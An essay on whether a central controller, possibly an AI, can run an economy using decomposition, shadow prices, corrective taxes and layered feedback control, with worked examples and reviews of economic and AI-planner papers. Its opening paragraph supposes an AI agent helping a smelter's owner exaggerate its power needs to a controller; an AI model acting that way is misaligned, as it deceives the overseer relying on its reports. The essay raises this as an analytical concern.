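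A defender of central control could reply that machines are easier to inspect than people. A controller might read an AI agent's instructions and logs, or run a copy of it to see what it would do, which it could never do with a foreman. Davidson goes further, arguing that delegating to a machine should not create the usual conflict of interest, since machines are not opportunistic. That may be right for agents that the controller has built and instructed itself. It is much less plausible for an agent working for the smelter, whose owner still has reason to exaggerate how much power the plant needs and can now use the agent to help make the case.

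## Splitting a central plan into local decisions with prices

A controller that cannot process all the information its subsystems hold can manage with less if it breaks the overall plan into small problems, leaves each one to the subsystem that has the details, and uses a price to make the solutions consistent. Lange proposed much the same for his planning board, but he assumed that trial and error would lead to the right prices. Economists and mathematicians have since worked out when a split plan does as well as one solved whole, what messages the controller and subsystems must exchange, and when the method fails.

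Suppose two workshops share 6 units of power. The first uses *x* units and the second *y*. The marginal value of power, meaning what a little more of it would add to output, is 12 − 2*x* in the first workshop and 8 − 2*y* in the second. It falls with use because each workshop does its most valuable jobs first. Adding up these gains, the first workshop makes goods worth 12*x* − *x*² and the second makes goods worth 8*y* − *y*², so the central problem is to

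maximise (12*x* − *x*²) + (8*y* − *y*²), subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 6.

An even split yields 42. But a little more power would then be worth 6 per unit in the first workshop and only 2 in the second, so the controller should move some across. It should stop when the two marginal values are equal, at *x* = 4 and *y* = 2. Both are then 4, and the total is 44. That common value is the shadow price of power. If the limit of 6 rose slightly, output would rise at a rate of 4 per unit. (A whole extra unit would add only 3.5, because the shadow price would fall to 3 along the way.)

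To find this answer directly, the controller needs both formulas. The alternative is to charge each workshop λ per unit of power and let it choose. In the mathematics, this means subtracting λ(*x* + *y* − 6) from the total, which turns the limit into a cost. The result can be rearranged as

(12*x* − *x*² − λ*x*) + (8*y* − *y*² − λ*y*) + 6λ.

The first bracket depends only on the first workshop's choice, the second bracket only on the second's, and the last term on neither. Each workshop can therefore maximise its own bracket alone. The first chooses *x* = 6 − λ/2 and the second chooses *y* = 4 − λ/2. At a charge of 4, they choose 4 and 2, the same amounts as in the full plan. The controller never learns what either workshop does with its power, and the workshops don't need to know about each other. Nobody has to pay money, since a program can subtract the charge when it compares its options.

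This works for any number of units, as long as they affect one another only through the shared limit. If fumes from the first workshop spoiled the second one's paint, *x* would appear in the second bracket too, and a price for power alone would not account for the damage.

### Break-even prices for a whole economy

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist, published a version of this idea for a whole economy in 1939. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, restates it for an economy in which no human takes part in production or management. In the model, process *k* runs at a rate *z*ₖ, and at a rate of 1 it uses up Inₖᵢ of commodity *i* and makes Outₖᵢ. Nature supplies an endowment of some commodities, such as land. The amount of commodity *i* left for consumers is

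*q*ᵢ = Endowmentᵢ + Σₖ *z*ₖ (Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ),

which cannot be negative. The aim is to maximise the value of what consumers get, at the prices they pay in the market. Some goods never reach consumers, such as engines that all go into cars. These have no market price, so the optimisation supplies shadow prices for them, which Kantorovich called "objectively determined valuations". The theorem states that no small change can improve a plan if, and only if, there are shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

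Power in the workshops is a good of this kind. Suppose a third workshop could turn a unit of power into goods worth 3. At a price of 4 it would lose 1, so it should stay idle. If its goods were worth 5, it would make a profit of 1, and the controller could raise total output by giving it a little of the others' power. So a plan that leaves a profitable process idle can be improved. The first workshop is consistent with the rule even though it makes goods worth 32 and pays only 16 for power. Its returns diminish because something else is scarce, such as its best machines. A full plan would put a shadow price on those too, and that charge would absorb the other 16.

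McAllester concludes that central optimisation is "essentially equivalent" to a free market of profit-seeking agents. The equivalence holds for the final allocation and its prices, but the theorem does not determine who should compute them, because one planner with all the data could arrive at the same prices as a million separate agents. The theorem also covers only small changes in a static, linear model, so a plan could pass the test even if a large reorganisation would be better. McAllester expects a real automated economy to improve in small steps, remeasuring consumer prices along the way, but leaves open how to design that process and keep it aligned with what people want. Purchases are an imperfect guide to what people want because the rich make more of them. McAllester sets this problem aside but notes that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

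### Finding the price

The simplest way to find the price is Lange's trial-and-error rule, which for the workshops becomes

λ ← λ + *s*(*x* + *y* − 6),

where *s* sets how strongly the controller reacts. If power is free to begin with, the workshops ask for 10 units. With *s* at 0.5, the price rises to 2, then 3, 3.5 and 3.75, so its distance from 4 halves each round.

The workshops' total request is 10 − λ, so each round multiplies the error by 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1, the price is correct after one round. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots but settles, and at 2 it alternates between 0 and 8. Above 2, each error would be larger than the last and the price would diverge, but neither the price nor a workshop's power use can fall below zero, so the swings are limited. With *s* at 2.5, the price jumps to 10, where the workshops together request only 1 unit, then drops back to 0 and repeats the cycle.

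Lange's scheme lacked this condition. If requests fell by 5 units for each unit increase in price, instead of by 1, the controller would have to keep *s* below 0.4. The controller therefore needs to know roughly how strongly the workshops respond to prices, but not what they make. A delay between a price change and the response narrows the safe range for *s* further.

### Exchanging proposals or allocations

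A price alone is a poor guide when returns do not diminish. If a process's inputs and outputs are proportional, it breaks even at the right price whether it runs at a rate of 1 or 1,000, so its manager has no reason to choose the correct rate. The manager wants to expand without limit if the input price is slightly too low, and to shut down if it is slightly too high.

*Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (Dantzig and Wolfe, 1960) describes a method in which a coordinator keeps and combines proposals from subsystems. In each round, the coordinator sends out prices, and each subsystem replies with its best plan at those prices, including how much of the shared resource it would use. The coordinator then finds the best mix of all the proposals so far and calculates new prices from that mix. For linear problems, the process reaches the optimum in a finite number of rounds.

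The workshops can use the same procedure, but because their values are curved, it only approaches the optimum. Suppose the coordinator starts with a price of 2. The first workshop proposes using 5 units to make goods worth 35, and the second proposes using 3 units to make goods worth 15. Together they want 8 units, so the coordinator accepts all of the first proposal and a third of the second, for a total value of 40. Another unit of power would allow another third of the second proposal, worth 5, so the new price is 5. At that price the workshops propose using 3.5 and 1.5 units, and the best mix of old and new proposals is worth 43. The next round raises the total to 43.75, close to the maximum of 44. This method gives the coordinator a feasible plan every round, whereas under the simple price rule the workshops request too much power until the price settles.

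*Two-Level Planning* (Kornai and Liptak, 1965) reverses the direction of the messages, so that the centre sends each sector an allocation and the sector replies with a shadow price for each resource. If the centre gives the two workshops 3 units of power each, they report shadow prices of 6 and 2. The centre then shifts power from the second to the first until both report 4. Kornai and Liptak treated the problem in general as a game between the centre, which chooses the allocation, and the team of sectors, which chooses the shadow prices. They proved that under certain conditions the value of this game equals the value of the best central plan. To approximate the solution, they used fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly makes its best response to the average of the other's past moves.

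Kornai tried mathematical planning in socialist Hungary. In *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, Kornai (1967) reported completed calculations for the cotton, man-made fibre and aluminium industries, projects in preparation for forty sectors, and the first trials for the whole economy. But in *Man-Machine Planning*, Kornai (1969) found that all the known decomposition methods were slow to converge. He proposed a rough version of Dantzig and Wolfe's method that could give a fairly good plan in the first round, with no guarantee of reaching the best one.

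Slow convergence mattered because each round required questionnaires and meetings. Edmond Malinvaud, a French economist who designed such procedures, thought planners could manage only a few rounds and should ask for only a few figures in each. *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning* (Andreff, 2026) says heavier demands would also have led enterprises to send false data. It concludes that Malinvaud's models influenced neither French planning nor the reforms in the Soviet bloc.

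With many participants, one round may be almost enough. Groves and Hart, in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, consider many firms that share a goal. Each firm calculates its demand from local information and takes exactly that amount, until the resource runs out. If the firms calculate their demands in the right way, output per firm approaches the full-information maximum as the number of firms grows. The few firms that arrive too late to get any of the resource hardly affect the average.

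### When software does the bargaining

When subsystems are programs, they can exchange thousands of messages in the time a ministry would need to post one. In *SOLID* (2025), a coordinator sends a common plan and a set of prices to a language model and a conventional optimiser. Each proposes changes, with a penalty for straying too far from the common plan. The coordinator reconciles their proposals, repeating the process until they agree. The penalty steadies the process because a small change in price no longer makes an agent jump from one extreme to the other.

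Even for software, rounds take a lot of computation when each one requires a long simulation of hundreds of thousands of agents. Amazon has this problem with inventory. Separate programs decide how much of each product to order, but all the deliveries share the same warehouse space and unloading capacity. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to forecast the capacity prices that would keep total orders within a set limit. In tests on historical data, combining this network with learned ordering policies gave better returns and kept orders closer to the limits than standard methods, with improvements of up to 50 per cent.

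That network enforces a plan that somebody has already chosen. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) added a model that predicts total capacity use at any proposed prices, so a planner can compare plans before choosing one. Both the network and this model use a summary of the current mix of products, because two sets of products with similar totals can respond differently to the same price. A sample of about 20,000 products was enough to set prices for 500,000.

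The prices controlled total use well but not perfectly. In simulations of a year's deliveries, the best version exceeded capacity by 1.6 per cent on average, compared with 8.6 per cent for a method that forecast each product separately and searched for suitable prices. But in weeks when capacity was tight, it still exceeded the limit by more than 10 per cent about one time in ten. On real data from a period of reduced capacity, the forecasts of total use were off by 11.1 per cent on average. Wang and colleagues have not tested the price-setting model in real operations. Amazon also wrote the ordering policies itself, so its planner did not have to guard against misleading information, as a regulator of independent firms would.

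### How little information prices need

Hayek's argument that prices reduce how much people need to know became a theorem in the 1970s, through the work of Leonid Hurwicz and of Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter. They considered people who know only their own tastes and possessions, and asked how many numbers these people must exchange to establish that no further trade could benefit one of them without hurting another. In a market, announcing the prices and everyone's trades is enough, because each person can then check that their own trade is the best they can afford.

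Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, gives the count for *K* people and *L* goods. Only relative prices matter, so there are *L* − 1 of them. A person's trade in the last good follows from their budget, and the last person's trades follow from everyone else's, which leaves (*K* − 1)(*L* − 1) trades to announce. The sum is

(*L* − 1) + (*K* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *K*(*L* − 1).

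With 1,000 people and 100 goods, that makes 99,000 numbers, only 99 of them prices. Under some technical conditions, no process that reaches efficient allocations while leaving each person's information private can use fewer than 99,000 numbers.

Under the theorem, an alternative to prices might need only slightly more numbers. Jordan describes a rule that maximises a measure of total welfare and needs at least *KL* numbers, or 100,000 in this example, which is about 1 per cent more than prices need. The proof relies on a simple family of tastes that each person could describe in full with 100 numbers. With another 100 per person for possessions, complete disclosure would take only 200,000 numbers. Prices save much more when people's tastes are too complicated to describe in a short list.

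Jordan also proved that the market process is the only one of this minimal size, but that result assumes that nobody ends up worse off than they started. A central controller with the authority to impose losses could, for example, have everyone trade as if they valued one good twice as much as they do. Jordan shows that this rule is also efficient and needs no more numbers than the market process, although it leads to a different allocation. The theorems are therefore a good reason for a controller to economise on messages, but it can do so without copying the market.

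Checking an allocation is also easier than finding one. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal 2006) compares the theorems' setting to one where an all-knowing oracle announces the answer and people only confirm it. The workshops could confirm a price of 4 at once, but with *s* at 0.5, the price rule's result was still slightly off after four rounds. In larger economies, there is no general guarantee of a quick search.

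The number of goods can also be enormous. Power at six on a cold evening is a different good from power at noon in June, and a complete set of markets would need a price for every date and circumstance. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* conjectures, without proof, that there may be a trade-off between the burden on a central planner and the burden on everyone else of following so many markets. Ova notes that the minimal-size result also requires that there be no externalities and that goods and production be smoothly divisible. Many industrial decisions don't meet the second requirement.

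### When no price works

Now two identical factories replace the workshops. Each needs 4 of the 6 units of power to make goods worth 12, and produces nothing with less. Only one can run, so the best plan yields 12. At a price of λ per unit, running a factory costs 4λ. Below a price of 3, running is profitable for both factories, but together they would need 8 units. Above 3, it is profitable for neither. At exactly 3, a factory earns zero profit whether it runs or stays idle, so the best plan is reached only if one happens to run and the other doesn't. If a separate coin toss decided whether each factory ran, that would happen half the time.

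Under Lange's rule, the price cannot settle here. If *s* is 0.5 and factories run when indifferent, the price goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and then back to 1, while demand switches between 8 units and none. Changing *s* would not help, because the right answer requires treating identical factories differently, which is impossible with a common price.

Prices do still provide an upper limit on what any plan could achieve. At a given λ, add the most profit each factory could make to the value of the 6 units of power:

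2 × max(0, 12 − 4λ) + 6λ.

This is never less than the value of the best feasible plan. For the factories, its minimum is 18, at λ = 3, which is 6 more than the 12 that the best plan can deliver, because the bound allows for one and a half factories. For the workshops, the minimum is 44, exactly the value of the best plan, so using prices loses no value there.

The gap matters less when there are many small units. If 100 such factories shared 302 units of power, the best plan would run 75 of them and yield 900, compared with an upper bound of 906, so a planner could be sure of being within 1 per cent of the optimum. Somebody would still have to choose which 75 to run, unless the factories differed enough for a rising price to shut them down one at a time.

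*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a price to divide a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model generates, among many questions. Tokens barely help with a hard question until it has enough for a full solution. The method raises a common price per token when the questions demand more than the budget, and gives no tokens to a question whose expected benefit is below its cost. When tokens were scarce, this achieved up to three times the accuracy of an equal split. The paper argues that one price always matches demand to the budget exactly, but this overlooks that demand drops suddenly when a question loses its allocation. Each test stream had 500 questions, though, so one such drop should leave only a small part of the budget unused.

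The controller can handle some indivisible goods with more elaborate prices, such as a price for a whole block of 4 units or for each possible bundle of goods. But Nisan and Segal show in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that finding the best division of *L* indivisible items between two agents can require a price for each of 2ᴸ − 1 bundles. For 30 items, that is more than a billion prices. The earlier theorems about short messages do not apply here because they assume a continuity that rules out discrete allocations.

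Local decision-makers can sometimes manage without a price. *A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process* (Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter, 1975) presents a process in which important steps depend on chance, and shows that it can reach optimal allocations of indivisible goods where competitive markets fail. But random trial takes time, and a factory cannot start and stop repeatedly while the process searches. For a few large plants, it is simpler for the controller to choose which one gets the 4 units and use a price to divide the other 2 among users that can take power in any amount.

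## What the centre should set: quantities, prices or taxes

A controller that knew both workshops' formulas could order them to use 4 and 2 units of power, or it could charge 4 per unit and let them choose, with the same outcome. Orders and prices lead to different outcomes when managers have their own aims or when the controller is unsure of the facts. Parson deals mainly with managers who have their own aims. Max, Parson's imaginary AI, has unlimited computing power but limited data. In Parson's scenario, goods are still scarce, firms still exist, and people still decide what to buy.

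### Three versions of Max

Quantity Max assigns every firm its inputs and its output quota. To do this, it needs data on what each firm could make from which inputs and on what consumers want. Managers decide only what happens inside the firm. Parson rejects this version because managers would misuse that freedom, not because Max would lack data or computing power.

The rejection of quotas is a little quick. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, points out that a manager with a quota still has a reason to meet it cheaply, as long as the firm bears part of its own costs. But the manager can cut costs by making worse goods, and customers cannot switch suppliers if Max has assigned them to one.

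Price Max sets the price of every input and product, including labour. Managers decide what to buy, how to produce and how much to sell. They keep the profit, which gives them an incentive to find cheaper suppliers or improve products. On Parson's reading, Lange's scheme lacked this incentive because the state would have taxed away each firm's whole surplus. Price Max has to suppress black markets, where people would trade at other prices.

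The weak point of Price Max is that, to find prices at which every market clears, it needs data on all the resources, techniques and preferences that buyers and sellers now reveal by trading. If it succeeded, it would mostly reproduce the prices that markets form anyway. Parson compares this to the Borges character who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

Pigovian Max, which Parson favours, therefore lets markets form the prices and then corrects them. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing externalities, the costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people who had no part in it. Suppose a smelter agrees to sell a tonne of aluminium for $2,000, and the fumes from making it do $150 of damage to the neighbours. Max adds a $150 tax and shows it to the buyer before the sale. If a product benefits outsiders, Max adds a subsidy. Managers still make all the decisions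 they make today, including what prices to charge.

This version mostly needs data on effects outside the transaction, such as where fumes go and how much people mind them. If a few goods like fossil fuels, toxic chemicals and fertiliser do most of the harm, Max could leave most prices almost unchanged. But Parson also wants Max to correct monopoly profits and deals in which one side knows too little, and for those it would also need data on the transactions themselves.

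### When an order beats a price

Parson assumes that Max gets its prices right. Weitzman asks what happens when the centre must give instructions before it knows what they will cost.

Suppose a controller wants the smelter to filter its fumes. It expects that at 10 tonnes a day, filtering one more tonne would cost $20 and be worth $20 to the neighbours. It can order the smelter to filter 10 tonnes a day, or tax unfiltered fumes at $20 a tonne, which should lead the smelter to choose the same amount. But the controller's estimate of the marginal cost may be $2 too high or too low.

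In this example, each further tonne raises the marginal cost by $2 and lowers the marginal benefit by $1. If the marginal cost turns out $2 higher than expected, the best amount is 9⅓ tonnes, where marginal cost and marginal benefit are both about $20.67. The smelter still filters 10 tonnes under the order, but only 9 under the tax, because it stops where its marginal cost reaches $20. The result is a third of a tonne too little under the tax and two thirds too much under the order. If the marginal cost turns out $2 lower than expected, the errors are the same size in the opposite direction.

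Weitzman's formula converts such misses into an expected gain or loss:

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

Δ is the average advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity. *C*″ is how much marginal cost rises with each further unit. *B*″ is the corresponding change in marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit adds less benefit than the last. σ² is the variance of marginal cost given what the controller knows, which is the average squared error of its estimate. If the estimate is always either 2 too high or 2 too low, σ² is 4.

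With *C*″ = 2 and *B*″ = −1, Δ is 4 × 1 / 8, or +0.5, so the tax is better by 50 cents a day on average. If the neighbours' benefit falls more steeply, with *B*″ = −4, Δ is 4 × (−2) / 8, or −1, and the order is better by a dollar. The best response to a high cost is then 9⅔ tonnes, which is closer to the order's 10 than to the tax's 9. The controller's uncertainty about the benefit does not appear in the formula because, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about cost, it causes the same expected loss under both methods.

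Prices therefore suit harms that rise steadily with the amount produced. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whether a factory emits a little more or a little less this year. Ordering a set quantity works well when even a small shortfall would do serious harm. Weitzman's example is a specialised ball bearing that a company makes for its own use. If production falls short, machines that need the bearing stand idle all along the line, while any surplus sits in a warehouse.

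The number of producers also matters. Suppose four smelters, each a quarter of the size, replace the single one, and the controller's errors about them are unrelated. In the steep case, the comparison shifts towards the tax, from −1 to +0.5, because the errors partly cancel in the total and a common tax leaves more of the filtering to whichever smelter can do it cheaply. If the controller relied on one model that misjudged all four in the same way, this benefit would disappear.

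Weitzman was struck by how rarely companies use prices internally. Ford and General Motors tried internal prices on a small scale, then went back to ordinary planning. Amazon, a later exception, uses internal prices for capacity in a system where programs make the local decisions.

### How much of the uncertainty AI can remove

Because σ² multiplies the whole formula, the difference between the order and the tax shrinks quickly as the controller's knowledge of costs improves. If AI halved the controller's typical error from 2 to 1, σ² would fall from 4 to 1, and the two results would shrink from +0.5 and −1 to +0.125 and −0.25. With no error, both would be zero, and the order and the tax would have the same effect.

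If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, it will remove the part of the error that arises because the smelter's engineers know things the controller does not. But Weitzman argues that even the engineers cannot say in advance what the cheapest method will be. They find it by experimenting once an order or a price gives them a reason to. Simulations might anticipate some of these results, but new materials and faults keep adding uncertainty, so σ² is likely to fall without reaching zero.

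AI could also let the centre correct mistakes sooner. Weitzman notes that if the centre could revise its instructions continually and producers responded at once, the choice between prices and quantities would no longer matter. This is nearly possible for a smelter's power use, which a computer can change in seconds. But a filter takes a year to build, and for long investments like this the controller will still have to choose its instrument before it knows the costs.

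### A tax that follows the harm

Weitzman's comparison limits the centre to a single tax rate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that this restriction produces his result. A state could instead publish a schedule in which the tax on each further tonne equals the harm that tonne does. In the steep case, the rate would be $20 when the smelter filters 10 tonnes and $24 when it filters 9. A smelter with high costs would then filter the optimal 9⅔ tonnes. The controller needs to know the harm but not the cost of filtering, so σ² no longer matters.

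Weitzman chose single prices and quantities partly because they are simple to understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people already pay income tax from a schedule. Software on both sides would make schedules even easier to use. The harder problem is that harm often depends on firms' total emissions, which no single firm knows when it decides how much to emit. The state could revise one common rate from period to period, or ask firms beforehand how much they would emit at each possible rate. Both methods work best with many firms, because a large firm could act strategically to influence the rate.

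Corrective taxes can work without the cost data that planners have always found hard to get, which is good support for Pigovian Max. Kaplow and Shavell show that when the harm is uncertain, the tax should equal the expected harm, but the controller then needs a sound estimate of the expected harm.

### Measuring harms that have no price

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, thought such estimates usually could not be made, because too many activities affect too many people, and damage to health or to a view is hard to express in money. A single-rate tax must also be based on the harm that would remain after the factory adjusts, rather than on today's harm. If a factory's smoke does 50 cents of harm per unit of output now, but would do only 20 cents once the factory had installed the right equipment, the correct tax is 20 cents. A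 tax schedule that varies with the amount of smoke avoids this problem, but only if somebody can estimate the harm at levels of smoke not yet observed.

Parson replies that regulators already value such harms using surveys and people's behaviour, and that Max could at worst copy their methods and could also combine them with far more scientific evidence. This is convincing for physical questions, such as how much fluoride reaches which fields, but less so for the value of an unspoiled view, where better surveys may only give a more precise average of answers that people made up on the spot.

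Baumol and Oates propose avoiding the valuation. A public authority picks a standard, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide in the city's air, and raises a uniform tax until the air meets it. Every firm reduces its emissions until a further cut would cost more than the tax, so the city reaches the standard at the lowest total cost. Baumol and Oates cite a calculation for water pollution in which the tax approach cost about half as much as direct controls. Parson gives Max the same option. The standard remains a judgement, but people can debate it without putting a price on cleaner air.

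Sometimes the taxed activity is hard to observe too. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where nobody can easily record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers a tax on each task a firm automates, because displaced workers are also customers, and their lost spending hurts other firms. The state would have to observe how much each firm automates to collect this tax, although records of AI purchases may make that easier.

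Even perfect measurement of harm would not be enough to set the right tax rate. Nye (2008) observes in *The Pigou Problem* that some harm remains visible after the people involved have made an efficient bargain. If the smelter already compensates a neighbouring farm for its fumes, a sensor would still detect them, and also taxing them would make the smelter cut back too far. Max would have to know about the agreement as well as the fumes.

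### Adjusting taxes without spoiling the prices

If Max cannot calculate the right tax at first, it can start with an estimate and correct it. Baumol and Oates warned that this process might never settle. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) partly answers this concern with a rule that updates each tax using the externality measured at people's current behaviour. If the process settles, it does so at the social optimum, but the proof that it will settle requires further conditions.

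Learning can also take many trials. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2024) studies a planner that sees only how traffic settles after each new set of road taxes. The paper's algorithm finds nearly the best taxes, but the proven upper limit on the number of trials grows with the square of the number of roads. With ten times as many roads, the planner could need a hundred times as many trials, each lasting until drivers have adjusted.

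A central planner can do worse by changing taxes too often. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), one language model set income taxes for 100 workers, also language models, who chose how many hours to work. The planner achieved 62 per cent of the best attainable welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps, 85 per cent when it changed them every 64 steps and 90 per cent at 128 steps, with no further gain from longer intervals. Each of these runs gave the planner between about 30 and 50 tax years, so the short intervals probably did worse because the planner judged each tax before workers had finished responding to it. A central AI may therefore have to wait months to find out whether a tax worked, even if it can recalculate every second.

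A separate danger is that people change their prices because they know Max will act on them. A flat tax of $150 a tonne gives them little reason to do this, since it stays the same whatever price the buyer and seller post. Taking away monopoly profits gives them more reason, because Max would have to calculate those profits from the price. If it took 80 per cent of any profit above a normal return, a seller who bargained for another $10 would keep $2 and might not bother. The two sides could also post a low price and pay the rest privately.

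Parson acknowledges that people might game their transactions or bargain less hard. Max might then have to check market prices against its own estimates, which would require much of the data that made Price Max impractical. In a footnote, Parson assumes that Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to become unreliable when used for control, is not a fundamental problem here. That assumption is reasonable for taxes on a few measurable harms, but it assumes away the main difficulty with a system that adjusts the profit on every sale.

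### Choosing the welfare measure

Simulations of AI-set taxes avoid much of the measurement problem, because the experimenters decide what counts as welfare. In *LOPT* (2023), a central planner learns to set taxes and allowances for simulated agents with conflicting interests by maximising their total reward. Karten and colleagues divided each worker's utility by the worker's income before adding up the results, so utility counted five times as much for a worker earning $20,000 as for one earning $100,000. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner did better than a standard formula for optimal income tax by improving equality with little loss of productivity. These results show that a model can pursue a goal it is given, but they are not evidence that it could find the right one.

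Parson thinks a modest Pigovian Max could work without an explicit measure of social welfare. It would add up what people would pay to avoid each harm and set the tax at that total. But poor people can afford to pay less, so Max would tax fumes more lightly in a poor district than in a rich one. Correcting for this means deciding how much weight to give each person, the judgement the modest version was meant to avoid.

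Parson suggests that four numbers might roughly define the objective function of a more ambitious Max: how much to favour the worse off, how much to discount the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh consumption against things like a clean environment. Parson would have a democratic process choose them. Each could have large effects. For example, a harm of $1 million in fifty years is worth about $608,000 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only about $87,000 at 5 per cent, so the discount rate alone could change a tax sevenfold.

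The four numbers also do not specify how to measure one person's welfare. Purchases are a poor guide to the welfare of a smoker who wants to quit. Parson imagines a personal AI that learns what its owner would want on reflection and tells Max only what it needs to know. It is also unclear what counts as an externality. Max could tax a firm for making its workers miserable, and Parson worries that it might go on to tax people for being grumpy or holding unpopular beliefs.

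### Does Max assume what its critics dispute?

An article on the pro-market website Human Progress, first published in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2025, mentions Max by name. It argues that prices form when people bid for scarce things with their own money, so a computer cannot collect them beforehand. Simulated bidding cannot replace this process, on this view, because nobody bears the losses. This is a strong objection to Price Max, but Parson gave up on that version for a similar reason. Under Pigovian Max, people still bid with their own money and can still go bankrupt. And without a tax or a bargain, the market puts no price on the smelter's fumes.

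The article's other argument does apply to Pigovian Max. If entrepreneurs expect opaque rules or confiscation, they invest less or leave, and the planner's data gets worse. The Cosmos Institute argues more broadly that people's expectations and ways of understanding the economy change when somebody observes them and intervenes. It also complains that in thought experiments about planning, people stipulate a system that overcomes each objection, then challenge opponents to prove it impossible. Parson's footnote on Goodhart's law fits that description, as does the assumption that sensors and good incentives would keep the tacit knowledge problem manageable, though Parson calls that assumption contestable.

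Parson can answer that governments already tax petrol and tobacco on rough estimates of harm, and that markets still function. Max would only have to estimate better than governments do. This is a good defence of AI-set taxes on a limited number of serious harms, where an error in one tax leaves most other prices informative. It is a much weaker defence of adjusting every transaction in the economy, because Max would then influence every price and have little left against which to check its estimates.

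## Local feedback loops beneath a central controller

A tax changes behaviour over weeks or months, and even a posted price needs somebody to read it and react. Some disturbances require a much faster response. If a large generator fails on a winter evening, the others begin to slow down at once, and the grid could collapse before a distant computer has gathered the readings, worked out a new allocation and sent it to factories. Engineers handle such problems with hierarchical control, in which upper layers set targets or limits and lower layers, which usually act faster, work within them.

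*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes three layers that recur in robots, power systems, the internet and bacteria. In an aircraft, the top layer chooses a destination, and the middle layer computes a path for the bottom layer to follow. Many times a second, the bottom layer compares the aircraft's position with the path, moves the control surfaces to close the gap, and reports the remaining error to the middle layer, which can plan a new path if necessary. An upper layer can replace the target at any time, but it doesn't move the rudder. The bottom layer can't choose another destination, though it may briefly leave the path in a gust to keep the aircraft stable.

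The upper layers have time for elaborate calculations, but the bottom layer has to use rules simple enough to evaluate instantly. Matni and colleagues argue that because no single component is both fast and flexible, a well-matched combination of layers can perform better than any one of them alone.

### Why a distant controller must react weakly

Suppose that *e*ₜ is the shortage of power at step *t*, and that a controller responds to each reading by adding a fraction *k* of the shortage it sees. If its readings are *d* steps old, the shortage follows

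*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* *e*ₜ₋*d*.

With current readings and *k* = 1, the controller eliminates a 100-megawatt shortage in one step. With readings one step old, the same rule never settles. The shortage stays at 100 for a step because the controller's reading predates it. The controller then adds 100 megawatts and eliminates the shortage, but its next reading still shows the old shortage, so it adds another 100 and creates a surplus. The shortage runs 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, and then the cycle repeats.

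The swings die out only if

*k* < 2 cos(*d*π / (2*d* + 1)).

At exactly this limit, the error keeps swinging by the same amount, and a full cycle takes 4*d* + 2 steps, or six when *d* is 1. The limit is 2 with no delay, as it was for the workshops' price rule, and falls to 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the strength the controller can safely use.

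Even below the limit, the error may overshoot many times before it settles. With a delay of ten steps, the controller avoids overshoot only if *k* is at most about 0.035, and at that value it takes nearly fifty steps to remove nine-tenths of the shortage. A local controller without the delay could do this in one step.

Under this rule, the limit is the same for a thermostat and a superintelligence. A more capable controller could use a different rule that accounts for the corrections it has already sent. With a perfect model of the grid, it could then correct the full 100 megawatts as soon as the signal of the shortage arrived. But the signal would still arrive ten steps late, and by then a problem that grew by a tenth each step would be about 2.6 times its original size. If the model were wrong, the controller would also miscalculate how much of each new reading its own corrections had caused,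 and would have to become cautious again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count the speed at which information can travel among the physical limits behind Hayek's argument, and AI cannot remove that limit.

A local loop also makes the distant controller's job easier. If each site removes most of a disturbance within a second, the centre only has to correct the rest, which changes slowly enough for a weak response to work.

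### The electricity grid

North American grids are designed to run at 60 cycles per second, or hertz. When demand exceeds supply, generators across the grid slow down together and the frequency falls, so each generator can detect the shortage from its own speed, without a message from anyone. Hayek thought prices worked in much the same way for users of tin, who could respond to a shortage without knowing its cause.

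The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America's grid, explains how control layers use this signal. The fastest layer is the governor, which works like a car's cruise control and raises a generator's output when frequency drops. At a typical setting, a generator would go from zero to full output if frequency fell by 3 hertz, so a 600-megawatt unit adds 20 megawatts for a fall of 0.1 hertz, provided it has that much to spare. Governors stop the fall but do not return frequency to 60 hertz, because they supply the extra power only while frequency stays low.

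Restoring the frequency is the task of automatic generation control, a program in each area's control room. It takes readings every two to six seconds and calculates the area's error as

(*actual exports* − *scheduled exports*) − 10*B* × (*actual frequency* − *scheduled frequency*),

where *B* is a negative number that represents how much help the area owes the rest of the grid. If *B* is −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz and a neighbour's generator fails, frequency might fall to 59.9 and the area's governors would send out an extra 50 megawatts. The first term is then 50 and the second also 50, so the error is zero and the program leaves the governors alone. Without the second term, the program would see 50 megawatts of unscheduled exports and order generators to cut back, withdrawing help in the middle of an emergency. So the upper layer needs a rough model of what the lower layer is going to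 do.

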